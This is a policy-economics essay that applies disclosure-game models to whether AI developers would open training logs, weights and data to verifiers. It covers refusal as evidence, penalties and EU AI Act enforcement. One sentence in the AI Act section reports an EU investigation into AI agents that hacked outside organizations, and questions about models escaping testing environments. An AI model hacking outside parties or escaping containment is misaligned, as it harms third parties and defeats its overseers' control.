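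The change in disclosure carries over only partly to the two-type model. A compliant developer with a secrecy cost below 10 discloses whether or not the verifier knows its cost. The low-cost firms that hide in Bird's model are those with poor results, and their counterparts here are violators, who refuse anyway. The gain in value does carry over, and it goes to the violators. If everyone knew that a developer's secrets were worth only 5, its refusal would prove its guilt and it would lose 100. If the verifier knows only that secrecy costs run up to 50, the same developer loses 13 by refusing, because compliant developers with more valuable trade secrets also refuse.

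Such a violator would naturally claim that its secrets were valuable. Bird assumes that firms can't prove their costs and that the market therefore ignores what they say about them. A verifier would likewise have to ignore the violator's claim unless there was some way to check it.

Inspections would probably happen more than once, so the verifier would get some indirect evidence about costs. In Bird's two-period model, a firm that discloses in the first period leads investors to think its cost is low, so they judge it more harshly if it doesn't disclose in the second. Under his assumptions about profits and costs, this generally makes low-cost firms disclose more and high-cost firms disclose less.

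As a rough equivalent for AI developers, suppose secrecy costs run up to 50 and a developer that isn't thinking ahead opens its logs in the first year. The verifier learns that the developer's cost is at most 13. Because that is well below 36, if the developer refuses a year later, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the verifier infers guilt from refusal. A developer that did think ahead would take into account that disclosing once commits it to disclosing again, and some with middling costs would presumably refuse from the start.

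### A general theory of random costs

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, built a framework that contains the two-type model as a close relative. A firm knows its value, x, and its disclosure cost, c, while investors know neither. The rest works as in the fixed-cost model, with P for the price investors pay for a silent firm:

P = E[x | x < P + c]

Different assumptions about c reduce this model to the older ones. If c is always zero, the result is full disclosure. A constant c gives the Jovanovic and Verrecchia model. If c is zero for some firms and infinite for others, the result is Dye's model, because a firm with no information behaves just like one with an infinite disclosure cost. The cost can also vary with the firm's value, or be negative for firms that benefit from disclosing. An infinitely negative cost represents a legal duty to disclose.

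In George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, an owner can keep a good car or sell it at the price buyers pay for cars they know nothing about. Keeping it is like disclosing, because the owner gets what the car is worth to him, minus what he loses by not having the cash.

To put the two-type model in these terms, let a compliant developer be worth 100 and a violator 0. A developer that refuses is worth 100 minus the penalty for refusing. Their equation gives the same condition as before, that a compliant developer discloses when its cost is at most μS. But some of their proofs assume that values are continuous, so each result needs to be checked separately for the two-type model.

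Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure is possible whenever no firm's disclosure cost exceeds the firm's value, although accounting researchers have often written as though any such cost must lead some firms to stay silent. The two-type version differs because a violator is worth nothing and so never discloses. But its silence reveals the violation, so the verifier still learns each developer's type, provided that no compliant developer's cost exceeds S.

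They also show that a small cost may not produce any silence. Their example is a distribution with more extreme values than a bell curve, in which every firm below the average is worth exactly 1 more than the average of the firms beneath it. If disclosure costs less than 1, no price for silence can sustain a threshold. With only two types, there is no such tail of very bad outcomes, but a small cost still produces no silence because a developer that refuses always loses at least πS. A secrecy cost below 10 therefore can't keep any compliant developer silent.

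The framework can have several equilibria at once, and the paper gives an example with three. Disclosure costs 3. A third of firms belong to a weaker group typically worth about 2.7, and the rest to a stronger group typically worth about 7.4. Investors might value silent firms at roughly 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and each valuation would be correct given which firms then stay silent. At 2.9, almost all the stronger firms disclose, so a silent firm is probably from the weaker group. At 3.7, about a sixth of the stronger firms stay silent, by calculation from the same figures. At 5.8, most of them stay silent, so the valuation reflects both groups.

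This is almost a two-type model. Its outer equilibria correspond to full disclosure and general refusal, and its middle one to the tipping point. Bertomeu and colleagues note that, oddly, a higher cost leads to more disclosure in the middle equilibrium. The same happens in the two-type model, where raising the secrecy cost from 20 to 50 reduces the number of compliant developers refusing at the tipping point from forty to ten. At the higher cost, refusal must arouse more suspicion to keep these developers indifferent between disclosing and refusing, so fewer innocent refusals can dilute it.

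For distributions like the bell curve, a single threshold is guaranteed even when costs are random, provided that the costs are unrelated to values. This guarantee doesn't cover values bunched at 0 and 100. In Dye's case, however, costs are either zero or infinite, and the equilibrium is unique whatever the distribution of values. That result does hold for bunched values, since developers with infinite costs always refuse, those with no costs always disclose, and nobody's choice depends on suspicion.

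### Which outcome would developers settle on?

If the same secrecy cost can support two outcomes, Bertomeu and colleagues offer an argument for expecting the one with less disclosure. Their argument relies on neologism-proofness, a test Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993 for situations where talk is free.

Suppose secrets are worth 20 and compliant developers have been disclosing. A developer refuses and argues that a refusal needn't mean guilt, because every developer, compliant or not, would be better off refusing if the verifier kept its suspicion at 10%. The verifier can check this reasoning. At a suspicion of 10%, a violator loses 10 instead of 100, and a compliant developer loses 10 instead of 20. Because every developer would want to make this argument, hearing it reveals nothing about who is compliant, and 10% is the correct suspicion. The argument is self-consistent, so the verifier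 has grounds to accept it.

The argument does not work in reverse. If every developer already refuses at a secrecy cost of 10, none of them gains by asking the verifier to treat refusal as guilt.

The paper's proof shows that only the equilibrium most favorable to silence can survive this test, so full disclosure survives only when no other equilibrium exists. The proof doesn't depend on a continuous range of values, and it also works in the two-type model with private costs. When C is 50, the speech for a suspicion of 13% appeals only to the ten violators and the sixty-six compliant developers with costs above 13, so 13% is again correct.

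If the argument is right, the pessimistic answer holds, and a violator blends in as soon as secrecy costs are large enough to make it possible. That requires a cost of 10 when everyone has the same cost, or a maximum cost of 36 when costs are evenly spread. The predictions also become more consistent, because in the selected equilibrium higher costs always reduce disclosure, and a wider spread of values, which here means a larger sanction, increases it.

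Greater uncertainty about costs has a less consistent effect. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when costs follow a bell curve, greater uncertainty reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large. In the two-type model, it can reduce or increase disclosure. With a known cost of 9, every compliant developer discloses. If a tenth of them have a cost of 90 and the others none, the average is still 9, but the high-cost developers can now refuse. With an average of 15, however, the selected outcome is universal refusal when the cost is known and full disclosure when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 30.

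The selection argument suits a stock market better than an inspection. Investors form a price but have no say in what silence should mean, whereas a verifier helps write the rules and can speak first, perhaps in the agreement itself. If it says in advance that it expects compliant developers to disclose, and they believe each other, that expectation will be correct at any common secrecy cost up to 100. A presumption of guilt can therefore be self-fulfilling in this range, but above 100 it would be wrong. A developer that refused could still logically make the speech, but a verifier has an obvious interest in not being persuaded.

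Developers may also have different goals from the managers in the framework, who care only about the price that follows their decision. The authors name this as one of the framework's main simplifications. A compliant developer that wanted the agreement to last, or wanted its rivals caught, might not want to make refusal normal. Another simplification is that firms disclose everything or nothing. A developer could hand over chip records but keep its architecture secret, and the verifier might learn something from that choice.

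Not all arguments for selecting an equilibrium lead to one with more silence. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that work on costless disclosure reached the opposite conclusion, that silence receives the lowest possible price in equilibrium. Bird uses a different test to choose among equilibria in his two-period model and selects the one with the most disclosure, although the multiple equilibria there arise from what the market believes after an unexpected announcement.

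Models of arms inspection differ in a similar way on whether expectations matter. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) considers a small state that may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections by a larger rival. Inspectors are reliable and cost almost nothing. Even so, the model always has one equilibrium in which the state never reveals what it has and another in which the state always reveals it.

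An unarmed state wants its enemy to wonder whether it has weapons, because that doubt helps deter an attack. An armed state may also prefer doubt, because admitting to weapons could suggest that it would share them with terrorists. Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can reduce the incentive to arm, since doubt alone gives a state some protection. This finding doesn't apply to developers hiding trade secrets, because they lose the reason to comply if all of them refuse verification.

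In contrast, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser study a nation that may have a bomb and can refuse inspection. If it refuses, its enemy must rely on imperfect intelligence to decide whether to attack. Their game has only one equilibrium, in which nations with and without a bomb act either differently or alike, depending on the circumstances. So self-fulfilling outcomes are common in models of refusal but not inevitable.

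### Spending money to be believed

A compliant developer whose secrets are worth more than the sanction does better by refusing to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues describe a way it could still be identified, at least in theory.

Firms in this model can publicly spend money on a report that nobody can verify. For example, a firm worth 4 that would have to pay 6 for verified disclosure spends 4 on the unverifiable report instead, and investors conclude from the amount that it is worth 4. This leaves the firm with nothing, but so would silence, because investors in this equilibrium value silent firms at zero. A firm worth less has no reason to imitate it, since spending 4 to receive a price of 4 gains nothing. Firms that can afford verified disclosure choose it and keep the difference between their value and its cost. A firm with no information can also use the unverifiable report, spending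 an amount equal to the average firm's value. Investors end up knowing everything, even though neither the information nor the technology for verifying it has changed.

In the two-type model, a compliant developer with secrets worth 150 might leave enough chips idle to lose 100. If the verifier accepted this as proof of innocence, the developer would be no worse off than if it had refused and been presumed guilty. A violator would lose 100 whether it copied the compliant developer or refused, so it would gain nothing by copying.

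The result still carries over, but it is very fragile. A violator that disliked being found guilty for any reason beyond the sanction, such as embarrassment, would idle its own chips and be cleared. The developer also has to destroy as much value as the sanction would have cost, which defeats the purpose of clearing its name. Bertomeu and colleagues note that firms that can't profitably disclose are left with nothing in this equilibrium, and they question whether managers would naturally coordinate on it.

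### What earnings forecasts suggest about the size of costs

No inspector has data on how developers respond to demands for training logs, but companies make a disclosure decision every year when they choose whether to forecast their earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues used 19,060 of these decisions to estimate how large disclosure costs are and how much they vary.

Their method relies on firms eventually reporting their earnings, whether or not the manager forecast them. They could therefore compare firms that issued forecasts with firms that didn't. They measured each result as its difference from analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of actual earnings per share.

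Managers were only slightly more likely to issue a forecast when earnings later turned out well. The published coefficients imply a forecast probability of about 34% for a firm whose earnings match expectations and 38% for one whose earnings are a standard deviation better. Many managers also forecast bad news. Neither a model with a single fixed cost nor Dye's model can explain that, because in both, firms never reveal anything below a threshold.

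The average cost of disclosure was estimated at 1.77 standard deviations, with a spread of 4.04. Both figures are large compared with the variation in what managers privately know, which is about 0.65. Under the paper's assumption that costs follow a bell curve, so wide a spread means that about a third of firms would have a negative cost, so they benefit from forecasting for reasons unrelated to the news. Investors appear to mark silent firms down by just 0.11. This resembles the upper rows of the table for AI developers, where so many innocent parties refuse that a refusal barely changes anyone's opinion.

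The estimates don't measure trade secrecy alone, because the cost in this framework includes anything that makes a manager reluctant to speak, from fear of lawsuits to not having a forecast. They also depend on costs being unrelated to the news. When the authors allowed costs and news to be correlated, the data ruled out strong negative correlations but couldn't identify a single answer, and the estimated costs changed with the assumed correlation. A verifier would face the same problem if violators' secrets were systematically more or less valuable than other developers'.

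It would also lack the later earnings reports that made the estimation possible. If nobody finds out which refusing developers broke the rule, the refusal rate among innocent developers remains a matter of judgment.

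## How much a refusal proves

A refusal is strong evidence of a violation only if compliant developers seldom refuse. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of violators who refuse divided by r, the share of compliant developers who refuse. In the two-type model every violator refuses, so the ratio is 1/r, and a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by that amount.

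If every violator refuses and one in twenty compliant developers does too, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by twenty, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 69%. Whether 69% is enough depends on what the verifier plans to do. A modest suspicion might justify sending more inspectors, but governments would presumably want to be much surer before they cut off another country's supply of chips.

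### Standards of proof

Suppose the verifier won't announce a finding until its confidence in a violation reaches q. Bayes' rule then sets a limit on the innocent refusal rate:

r ≤ [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − q) / q]

With a prior of 10%, a finding at 50% confidence requires an innocent refusal rate of at most 11%. A finding at 90% confidence requires at most 1.2%. The limits for other priors follow from the same formula:

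| Prior, π | Highest r for 50% confidence | Highest r for 75% confidence | Highest r for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 11% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 50% | any | 33% | 11% |

If there are ten violators and ninety compliant developers, and all ten violators refuse, a refusal meets the 50% standard as long as no more than ten compliant developers also refuse. The 90% standard allows only one compliant developer to refuse. If a second does, confidence that a developer who refuses is a violator falls to 83%.

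A verifier would also struggle to show that the rate was this low. If 26 developers all opened their records and were found compliant, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 11% of compliant developers refuse. To be as confident that the rate was below 1.2%, it would need about 240 disclosures without a refusal, and far fewer than 240 companies train the most advanced models. Asking the same few companies again would help less, because a company that has agreed once will probably agree again.

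The refusal doesn't have to be the only evidence, though. Raising a 10% prior to 90% confidence takes a combined likelihood ratio of 81. If half of compliant developers refuse, the refusal supplies a factor of 2 and other evidence must supply about 40. If one in ten refuses, other evidence needs to supply only about 8. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that might provide this evidence, including monitors attached to chips, interviews with staff and whistleblower programs. The verifier has to avoid counting evidence twice. If a whistleblower's report prompted the demand for records, the report is already part of the prior.

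### What the sanction has to outweigh

A compliant developer refuses when its secrecy cost is above μS, the confidence level multiplied by the sanction, so each standard of proof implies a minimum sanction. For a refusal to give 50% confidence, no more than 11% of compliant developers can have secrecy costs above half the sanction. For 90% confidence, no more than 1.2% can have secrecy costs above nine-tenths of it. The sanction therefore has to exceed the secrecy cost of nearly every compliant developer, not just the average cost.

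For example, suppose most secrecy costs are low and a few are very high, following an exponential distribution with an average of 20. Half are then below 14, and about one in 150 is above 100. Suppose also that the prior probability of a violation is 10%. With a sanction of 50, two and a half times the average cost, 71% of compliant developers refuse, and a refusal raises suspicion only to 13%. With a sanction of 100, about 1% refuse, and suspicion reaches nearly 92%. Doubling the sanction turns refusal from very weak evidence into strong evidence because each compliant developer that discloses its data makes refusal more damaging for the others.

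A verifier can't always choose such a large sanction. A coalition may be unwilling to impose trade restrictions that hurt its own members, and some developers could lose more by revealing their secrets than from any sanction it can credibly threaten.

### Developers with no records to show

No sanction can make a developer hand over records it doesn't have. Logs get lost, companies close down their old computing clusters, and a small team may never have recorded what an inspector later asks for. If a share m of compliant developers is in this position, the innocent refusal rate can't fall below m, and suspicion has a ceiling:

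highest μ = π / (π + (1 − π) × m)

With a prior of 10% and m, the share of compliant developers that lack records, at 5%, the ceiling is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045), or about 69%. This matches the earlier result for developers whose secrets were worth more than the whole sanction. A heavy enough sanction would eventually persuade those developers to disclose, but developers without records would only be punished more, because they have nothing to hand over. The ceiling is 92% if 1% of compliant developers lack records and 53% if 10% do. A verifier that wants 90% confidence needs fewer than 1.2% of compliant developers to lack records, even if no developer refuses in order to protect secrets.

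Iraq was in roughly this position before the 2003 war. It had secretly destroyed much of its stock of banned weapons in 1991 and had kept too few records to prove it. The United States took the gaps as a sign of hidden weapons, but its own inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

Some developers will have only part of a record, which creates another way to hide. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers hedge funds that trade privately before they open to outside investors. Investors don't know how long this private period lasted, so a fund with poor early returns can omit them and pretend its record is shorter. A developer could likewise hand over its logs from June onward and claim its logging system didn't exist in May. To detect this, the inspector would have to know independently when the logging began.

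Records of things that change can also lose their value with age. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the owner of an exact but possibly outdated observation decides whether to pay for a certificate of its age. The owner certifies only fresh observations. Disclosure is never complete, however small the certification cost, because an old observation is worth hardly more than a slightly older one. A count of the chips in a data center might fit this model, since last year's count is poor evidence of where the chips are now. Training logs should age better, because they describe a run that has finished.

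Record-keeping rules can lower m. A developer that knows before a run which logs it must keep, and for how long, has few innocent reasons for lacking them later. The rules also let the verifier penalize missing logs without deciding what they contained.

### Presuming guilt or penalizing the refusal

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to handle a party that won't cooperate, but they don't compare them. The verifier could presume that the party has broken the underlying rule, or the agreement could define non-cooperation as a breach of procedure.

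A refusal can itself be a breach. In 1993, North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect two sites near its Yongbyon reactor. The agency's board found that North Korea had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, without having to determine what was at the sites. The board added that the agency couldn't rule out the diversion of nuclear material, and reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

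In the two-type model, a presumption means that the verifier imposes the full sanction on anyone who refuses. Compliant developers with secrecy costs up to S then disclose. Those with higher costs, and those without records, are punished for a violation they didn't commit. The presumption also results in a false finding against them. Other countries might then abandon the rule, believing a rival has already broken it.

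A fixed penalty for refusing, f, rests on a fact that nobody disputes. It comes on top of whatever the developer loses through suspicion, so a compliant developer discloses when:

c ≤ μS + f

The penalty can be small. In the example where every compliant developer has secrets worth 20, the sanction is 100 and the prior is 10%, universal refusal survives because refusing costs only 10, while disclosing costs 20. Adding a penalty just above 10 makes refusing cost more than disclosing, even at the lowest suspicion, so every compliant developer discloses and none of them pays the penalty.

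The penalty works in a similar way when costs are spread evenly from 0 to 50:

| Fixed penalty, f | Suspicion after a refusal, μ | Compliant developers refusing, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 66 |
| 5 | 16% | 52 |
| 8 | 21% | 38 |
| 9 | 100% | none |

A penalty of 9 is less than a tenth of the sanction, but it is enough to restart the unraveling. The verifier can impose it without inferring anything from the refusal, yet the penalty makes a refusal much stronger evidence of a violation. Some violators may even confess. At a suspicion of 100%, a violator that refuses loses 109, while one that confesses loses 100 plus the value of its secrets, so confessing is better if those secrets are worth less than 9.

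Most of this effect depends on refusal still being treated as grounds for suspicion. If the law forbade any adverse inference, μS would drop out and only developers with secrecy costs below f would disclose. A penalty of 9 would then persuade 16 of the 90. Persuading all of them would take a penalty of 50, but a violator would rather pay 50 and keep the violation hidden than face a sanction of 100.

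The main argument against a fixed penalty is that it also falls on compliant developers with valuable secrets. If costs run up to 200 and the penalty is 50, about 61 compliant developers still refuse and suspicion is only 14%. Each of them loses 64, the same as each of the ten violators. The penalty achieves less than it seems to in this case, because six in every seven developers it falls on are compliant and are protecting secrets. A presumption would be worse for all 61. About 16 of them would disclose and lose secrets worth between 64 and 100, and the other 45 would still refuse and lose 100 along with their reputation.

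A fixed penalty therefore looks better than a presumption if a small incentive would persuade nearly everyone to disclose. If many secrets are worth more than any plausible penalty, neither approach identifies the violators, but a penalty at least doesn't require the verifier to claim to have identified them.

### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes the procedural approach. It covers providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and the European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act penalizes withholding, though it doesn't cap training runs. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request for documents or information, gives misleading answers, or denies access to a model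 that the Commission wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing to provide information as for breaking its substantive rules. If the Commission imposed the maximum for both, a violator would gain little by refusing. But the Commission sets each fine by the nature, gravity and duration of the offense, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The fine for refusing might well be smaller than the fine for the violation that the information would have revealed.

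For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine is limited to €600 million. If opening its records would cost the developer €2 billion in lost advantage, it would rather pay the fine. But according to Mondaq, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. For certain AI systems that it supervises directly, the office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, the total passes 3% of a year's turnover after about seven months, so a long enough refusal would eventually cost the developer more than opening its records, however much its secrets are worth.

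These powers are new; enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

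The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, companies have no duty to answer a simple request for some AI systems. But model providers must supply the information under Article 91, whose wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and pointed out that a request doesn't imply a violation. The procedural rules for fines were also still in draft that month. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, with a maximum of ten years. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model provider under the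 Act, so nobody yet knows how it will treat a company that refuses outright.

A company might also refuse because it disputes the Commission's authority. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Nothing suggests that either company has refused to cooperate. But a developer with nothing to hide could still decline on those grounds, which would raise the innocent refusal rate.

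### Announcing in advance what a refusal will mean

A verifier could try to prevent these problems by declaring in advance that it will treat any refusal as proof of guilt. Bertomeu and colleagues show that whenever full disclosure is possible, assuming the worst about those who stay silent can sustain it. In the two-type model, the declaration is believable as long as every compliant developer has its records and no secret is worth more than the sanction.

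A verifier's promise to treat refusal as proof is much less believable when some compliant developers will refuse regardless. If 5% of compliant developers are missing their records, the verifier will privately put the probability that a refusing developer is guilty at 69%. If it punishes everyone who refuses, it punishes four or five compliant developers along with the ten violators. It may then want to make exceptions, especially for a powerful state or a company that many others depend on. Developers can foresee this, and if they expect the verifier to relent half the time, it needs twice the sanction to exert the same pressure.

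An agreement could make the response to a refusal automatic, but an automatic response could be abused. Where a verification mechanism can also enforce the rules, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects against abuse, but each additional approval required makes punishment less certain.

A fixed penalty is easier to promise because the verifier only has to establish that the developer refused. The EU must state the purpose of each request, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a provider knows what it is being asked to do. But the Commission still decides whether to impose a fine, and companies will probably learn more from its early decisions than from the text of the law.

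### Whether people are skeptical enough

All of these calculations assume that the verifier draws the right conclusion from silence. In experiments, many people don't.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling with a game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should have revealed it.

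Senders showed favorable numbers and held back unfavorable ones. How much they held back depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were too trusting. Suppose that only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, in equal numbers, so the correct guess is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.2 instead, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent, and the unraveling stops.

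Receivers showed this lack of skepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. This is discouraging for arms control, where refusals would be rare and the truth behind them might never come out, so a verifier might go years without learning whether it had interpreted any of them correctly.

Later experiments found similar results. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2021) let some participants talk to others and gave some a more realistic setting based on hygiene ratings. Neither change made receivers noticeably less naive, and unraveling remained incomplete. Senders with middling results were partly responsible, because they would have gained by disclosing more often. In the laboratory, competition between senders has increased disclosure but has not made receivers' guesses about hidden information significantly more skeptical.

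Skepticism also depends on whether people want to know the truth. When experimenters gave receivers a reason to prefer one answer, the receivers interpreted incomplete evidence differently. Similarly, a government that had staked its reputation on an agreement might be too ready to accept a developer's excuse, while one that wanted to leave the agreement might be too ready to reject it.

How much a refusal proves also depends on who made the decision. Avoyan and Onuchic, in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, studied groups that decided jointly whether to disclose a result. When a group stayed silent, receivers were generally more skeptical of the members with more power over the decision. If a government can veto an inspection of one of its laboratories, a refusal may therefore count more against the government than against the laboratory, which might have been willing to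 open its logs.

Studies of real markets have found similar results. Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings already had labels while most of the fattier ones didn't, so shoppers could have guessed that an unlabeled dressing was probably high in fat. Yet sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels. In 2012 Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported that when studios hid a film from critics before release, it earned 20–30% more in the United States than its quality would predict, apparently because some moviegoers didn't realize that studios hide bad films.

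Shoppers and moviegoers have little at stake, and a professional inspector would know that silence can be strategic. The United States, if anything, judged Iraq's missing records too harshly. But politicians without an inspector's training often decide on sanctions, and they could easily be more or less skeptical than the model assumes.

Suppose officials are not skeptical enough. Half of those who decide on a response draw the correct inference from a refusal, while the other half ignore it and keep their suspicion at 10%. The penalty depends on their average suspicion. When all compliant developers disclose, the correct suspicion of a refusal is 100%, but the average is only 55%. With a sanction of 100, the penalty for refusing is now 55, so full disclosure is possible only if secrets are worth 55 or less. Universal refusal is still possible if secrets are worth 10 or more, because when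 everyone refuses, 10% is the correct suspicion and both groups hold it.

If secrecy costs are spread evenly, the verifier has to bring the highest one below 26 to eliminate partial pooling, whereas 36 would be low enough for a fully skeptical verifier. Deterrence is also weaker, because a violator that refuses while other developers disclose loses 55 instead of 100. A fixed penalty can make up for part of this because it doesn't depend on how well anyone draws inferences. For instance, if every compliant developer's secrets were worth 60, a penalty of 5 would make full disclosure possible again.

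## What AI developers and states lose by disclosing

Whether a compliant developer refuses depends on what its records contain and who might obtain them. Suppose a developer would lose 200 if a rival obtained its model weights, in units where the sanction for a violation is 100. If it expects a 2% chance of a leak from its national regulator, its expected loss from showing the regulator the weights is 4. If it expects a 10% chance of a leak from an international inspectorate, because rival governments supply some of the inspectors, the expected loss is 20. If it handed the weights to a rival state, it would lose 200.

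In an illustrative case with a prior of 10%, compliant developers would disclose if the secrecy cost were 4 and refuse if it were 200. At 20, either general disclosure or general refusal could persist. A verifier could therefore get three different results from the same demand by changing who receives the data, since that changes the secrecy cost.

### Weights

A rival that copies a model's weights can run the model immediately if it has enough chips. The owner can't recall the copy, but the loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one.

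The money the rival saves on training is a rough measure of its gain. A run that uses 20,000 chips for 87 days takes about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost about $104 million at an assumed $2.50 each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could train an equivalent model for about $52 million eight months later and about $13 million after two years. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and changes in chip prices. The owner's loss could be much larger than the rival's saving if the owner's sales depend on having the best model.

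Rivals can already capture some of a model's value through distillation, which means sending it questions and training their own model on the answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that distillation captures most of that value. Models trained by imitation do badly on long tasks because they learn the original's answers but not how it recovers from mistakes. The intermediate reasoning would be more useful to a copier than the final answers. If this is right, a rival with the weights has much more of the model's value than a rival who can only query it.

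Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models. They lose nothing by giving inspectors a file that anyone can download, so secrecy couldn't explain a refusal to share it. They may still have unreleased models to protect.

A public leak of a model's weights would also hurt people outside the company, since criminals could strip out the model's safeguards. The developer's secrecy cost may not include that harm, but a verifier should count it when deciding how to handle the weights.

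### Algorithms and architectures

Methods are harder to protect than weights, which are files that a company can lock up, because methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some methods, and they identify 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. A leak could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. It would also be hard to contain, because an inspector who has understood a method can't unlearn it.

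Demands for weights and for methods overlap, because weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

It isn't clear how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from secret methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the computation used to train them. For the best models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. Methods mattered more for smaller models. Compared with small developers, the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its computation, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

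If everyone else's methods improve roughly threefold a year, as the eight-month halving implies, a 2.3-fold advantage lasts about nine months and a 60-fold advantage lasts nearly four years. Mertens and colleagues find slightly faster shared progress, 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months, which would shorten both leads.

A leak probably wouldn't give a rival the whole efficiency advantage. The estimates of that advantage also count good data and skilled engineering, which a rival can't copy from a document. Even within a company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others, so efficiency doesn't come from a single method that a rival could steal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some innovations suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and software. However, the study's data end in early 2025 and rely mainly on one test of general knowledge and reasoning.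 Secret methods may matter more for the long, practical tasks that developers now train models to do.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that trade secrets, unlike patents, do not expire, but that rivals can legally reverse-engineer them or find another way to the same result. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that employees take general know-how to new jobs despite confidentiality agreements. Many methods therefore spread without inspection, and a developer that discloses one loses the time it would otherwise have stayed secret.

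American law treats information as a trade secret only if it isn't generally known, it is valuable for that reason, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Publishing a method would permanently end this protection, but showing it to a regulator bound to confidentiality probably wouldn't.

To verify a cap on training computation, an inspector may need only a few facts about the model's architecture, which would reveal much less than the training code would.

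### Training logs

The total chip-hours, tokens and dates of a finished run reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Detailed logs reveal more, and records of earlier experiments may reveal the most.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites evidence that developers found about half of the innovations behind two well-known models using the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A rival may be able to find the same ideas with few chips and still have to pay for large tests to learn which ones scale. For example, if a developer ran ten large tests at $5 million each and two succeeded, disclosing its logs could save a rival the $40 million cost of repeating the eight that failed.

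How much developers and states lose by disclosing depends heavily on the rule being verified. Scher considers agreements that ban some kinds of research, for which inspectors might review code, experiment logs and training data. Verifying such a ban would expose far more than verifying a cap on training runs, so compliant developers would have more reason to refuse inspection.

Totals can also reveal sensitive information if inspectors collect them often enough. Daley warns that a series of totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Patterns of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. Whoever keeps the data can analyze it again later with better AI. Individual training methods go out of date, so disclosing old logs should generally do less harm than disclosing new ones, but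 a record of national computing capacity could stay useful for longer.

### Training data

Much of the text used to train large models comes from the public internet, where rivals can collect it themselves. A leak would help them more if it revealed how a developer had filtered and combined that text, or if it included material the developer had commissioned, licensed or gathered from users. Such data may hold their value longer than model weights, because a rival can use them to train several generations of models. After a leak, the developer can't regain exclusive use of the data.

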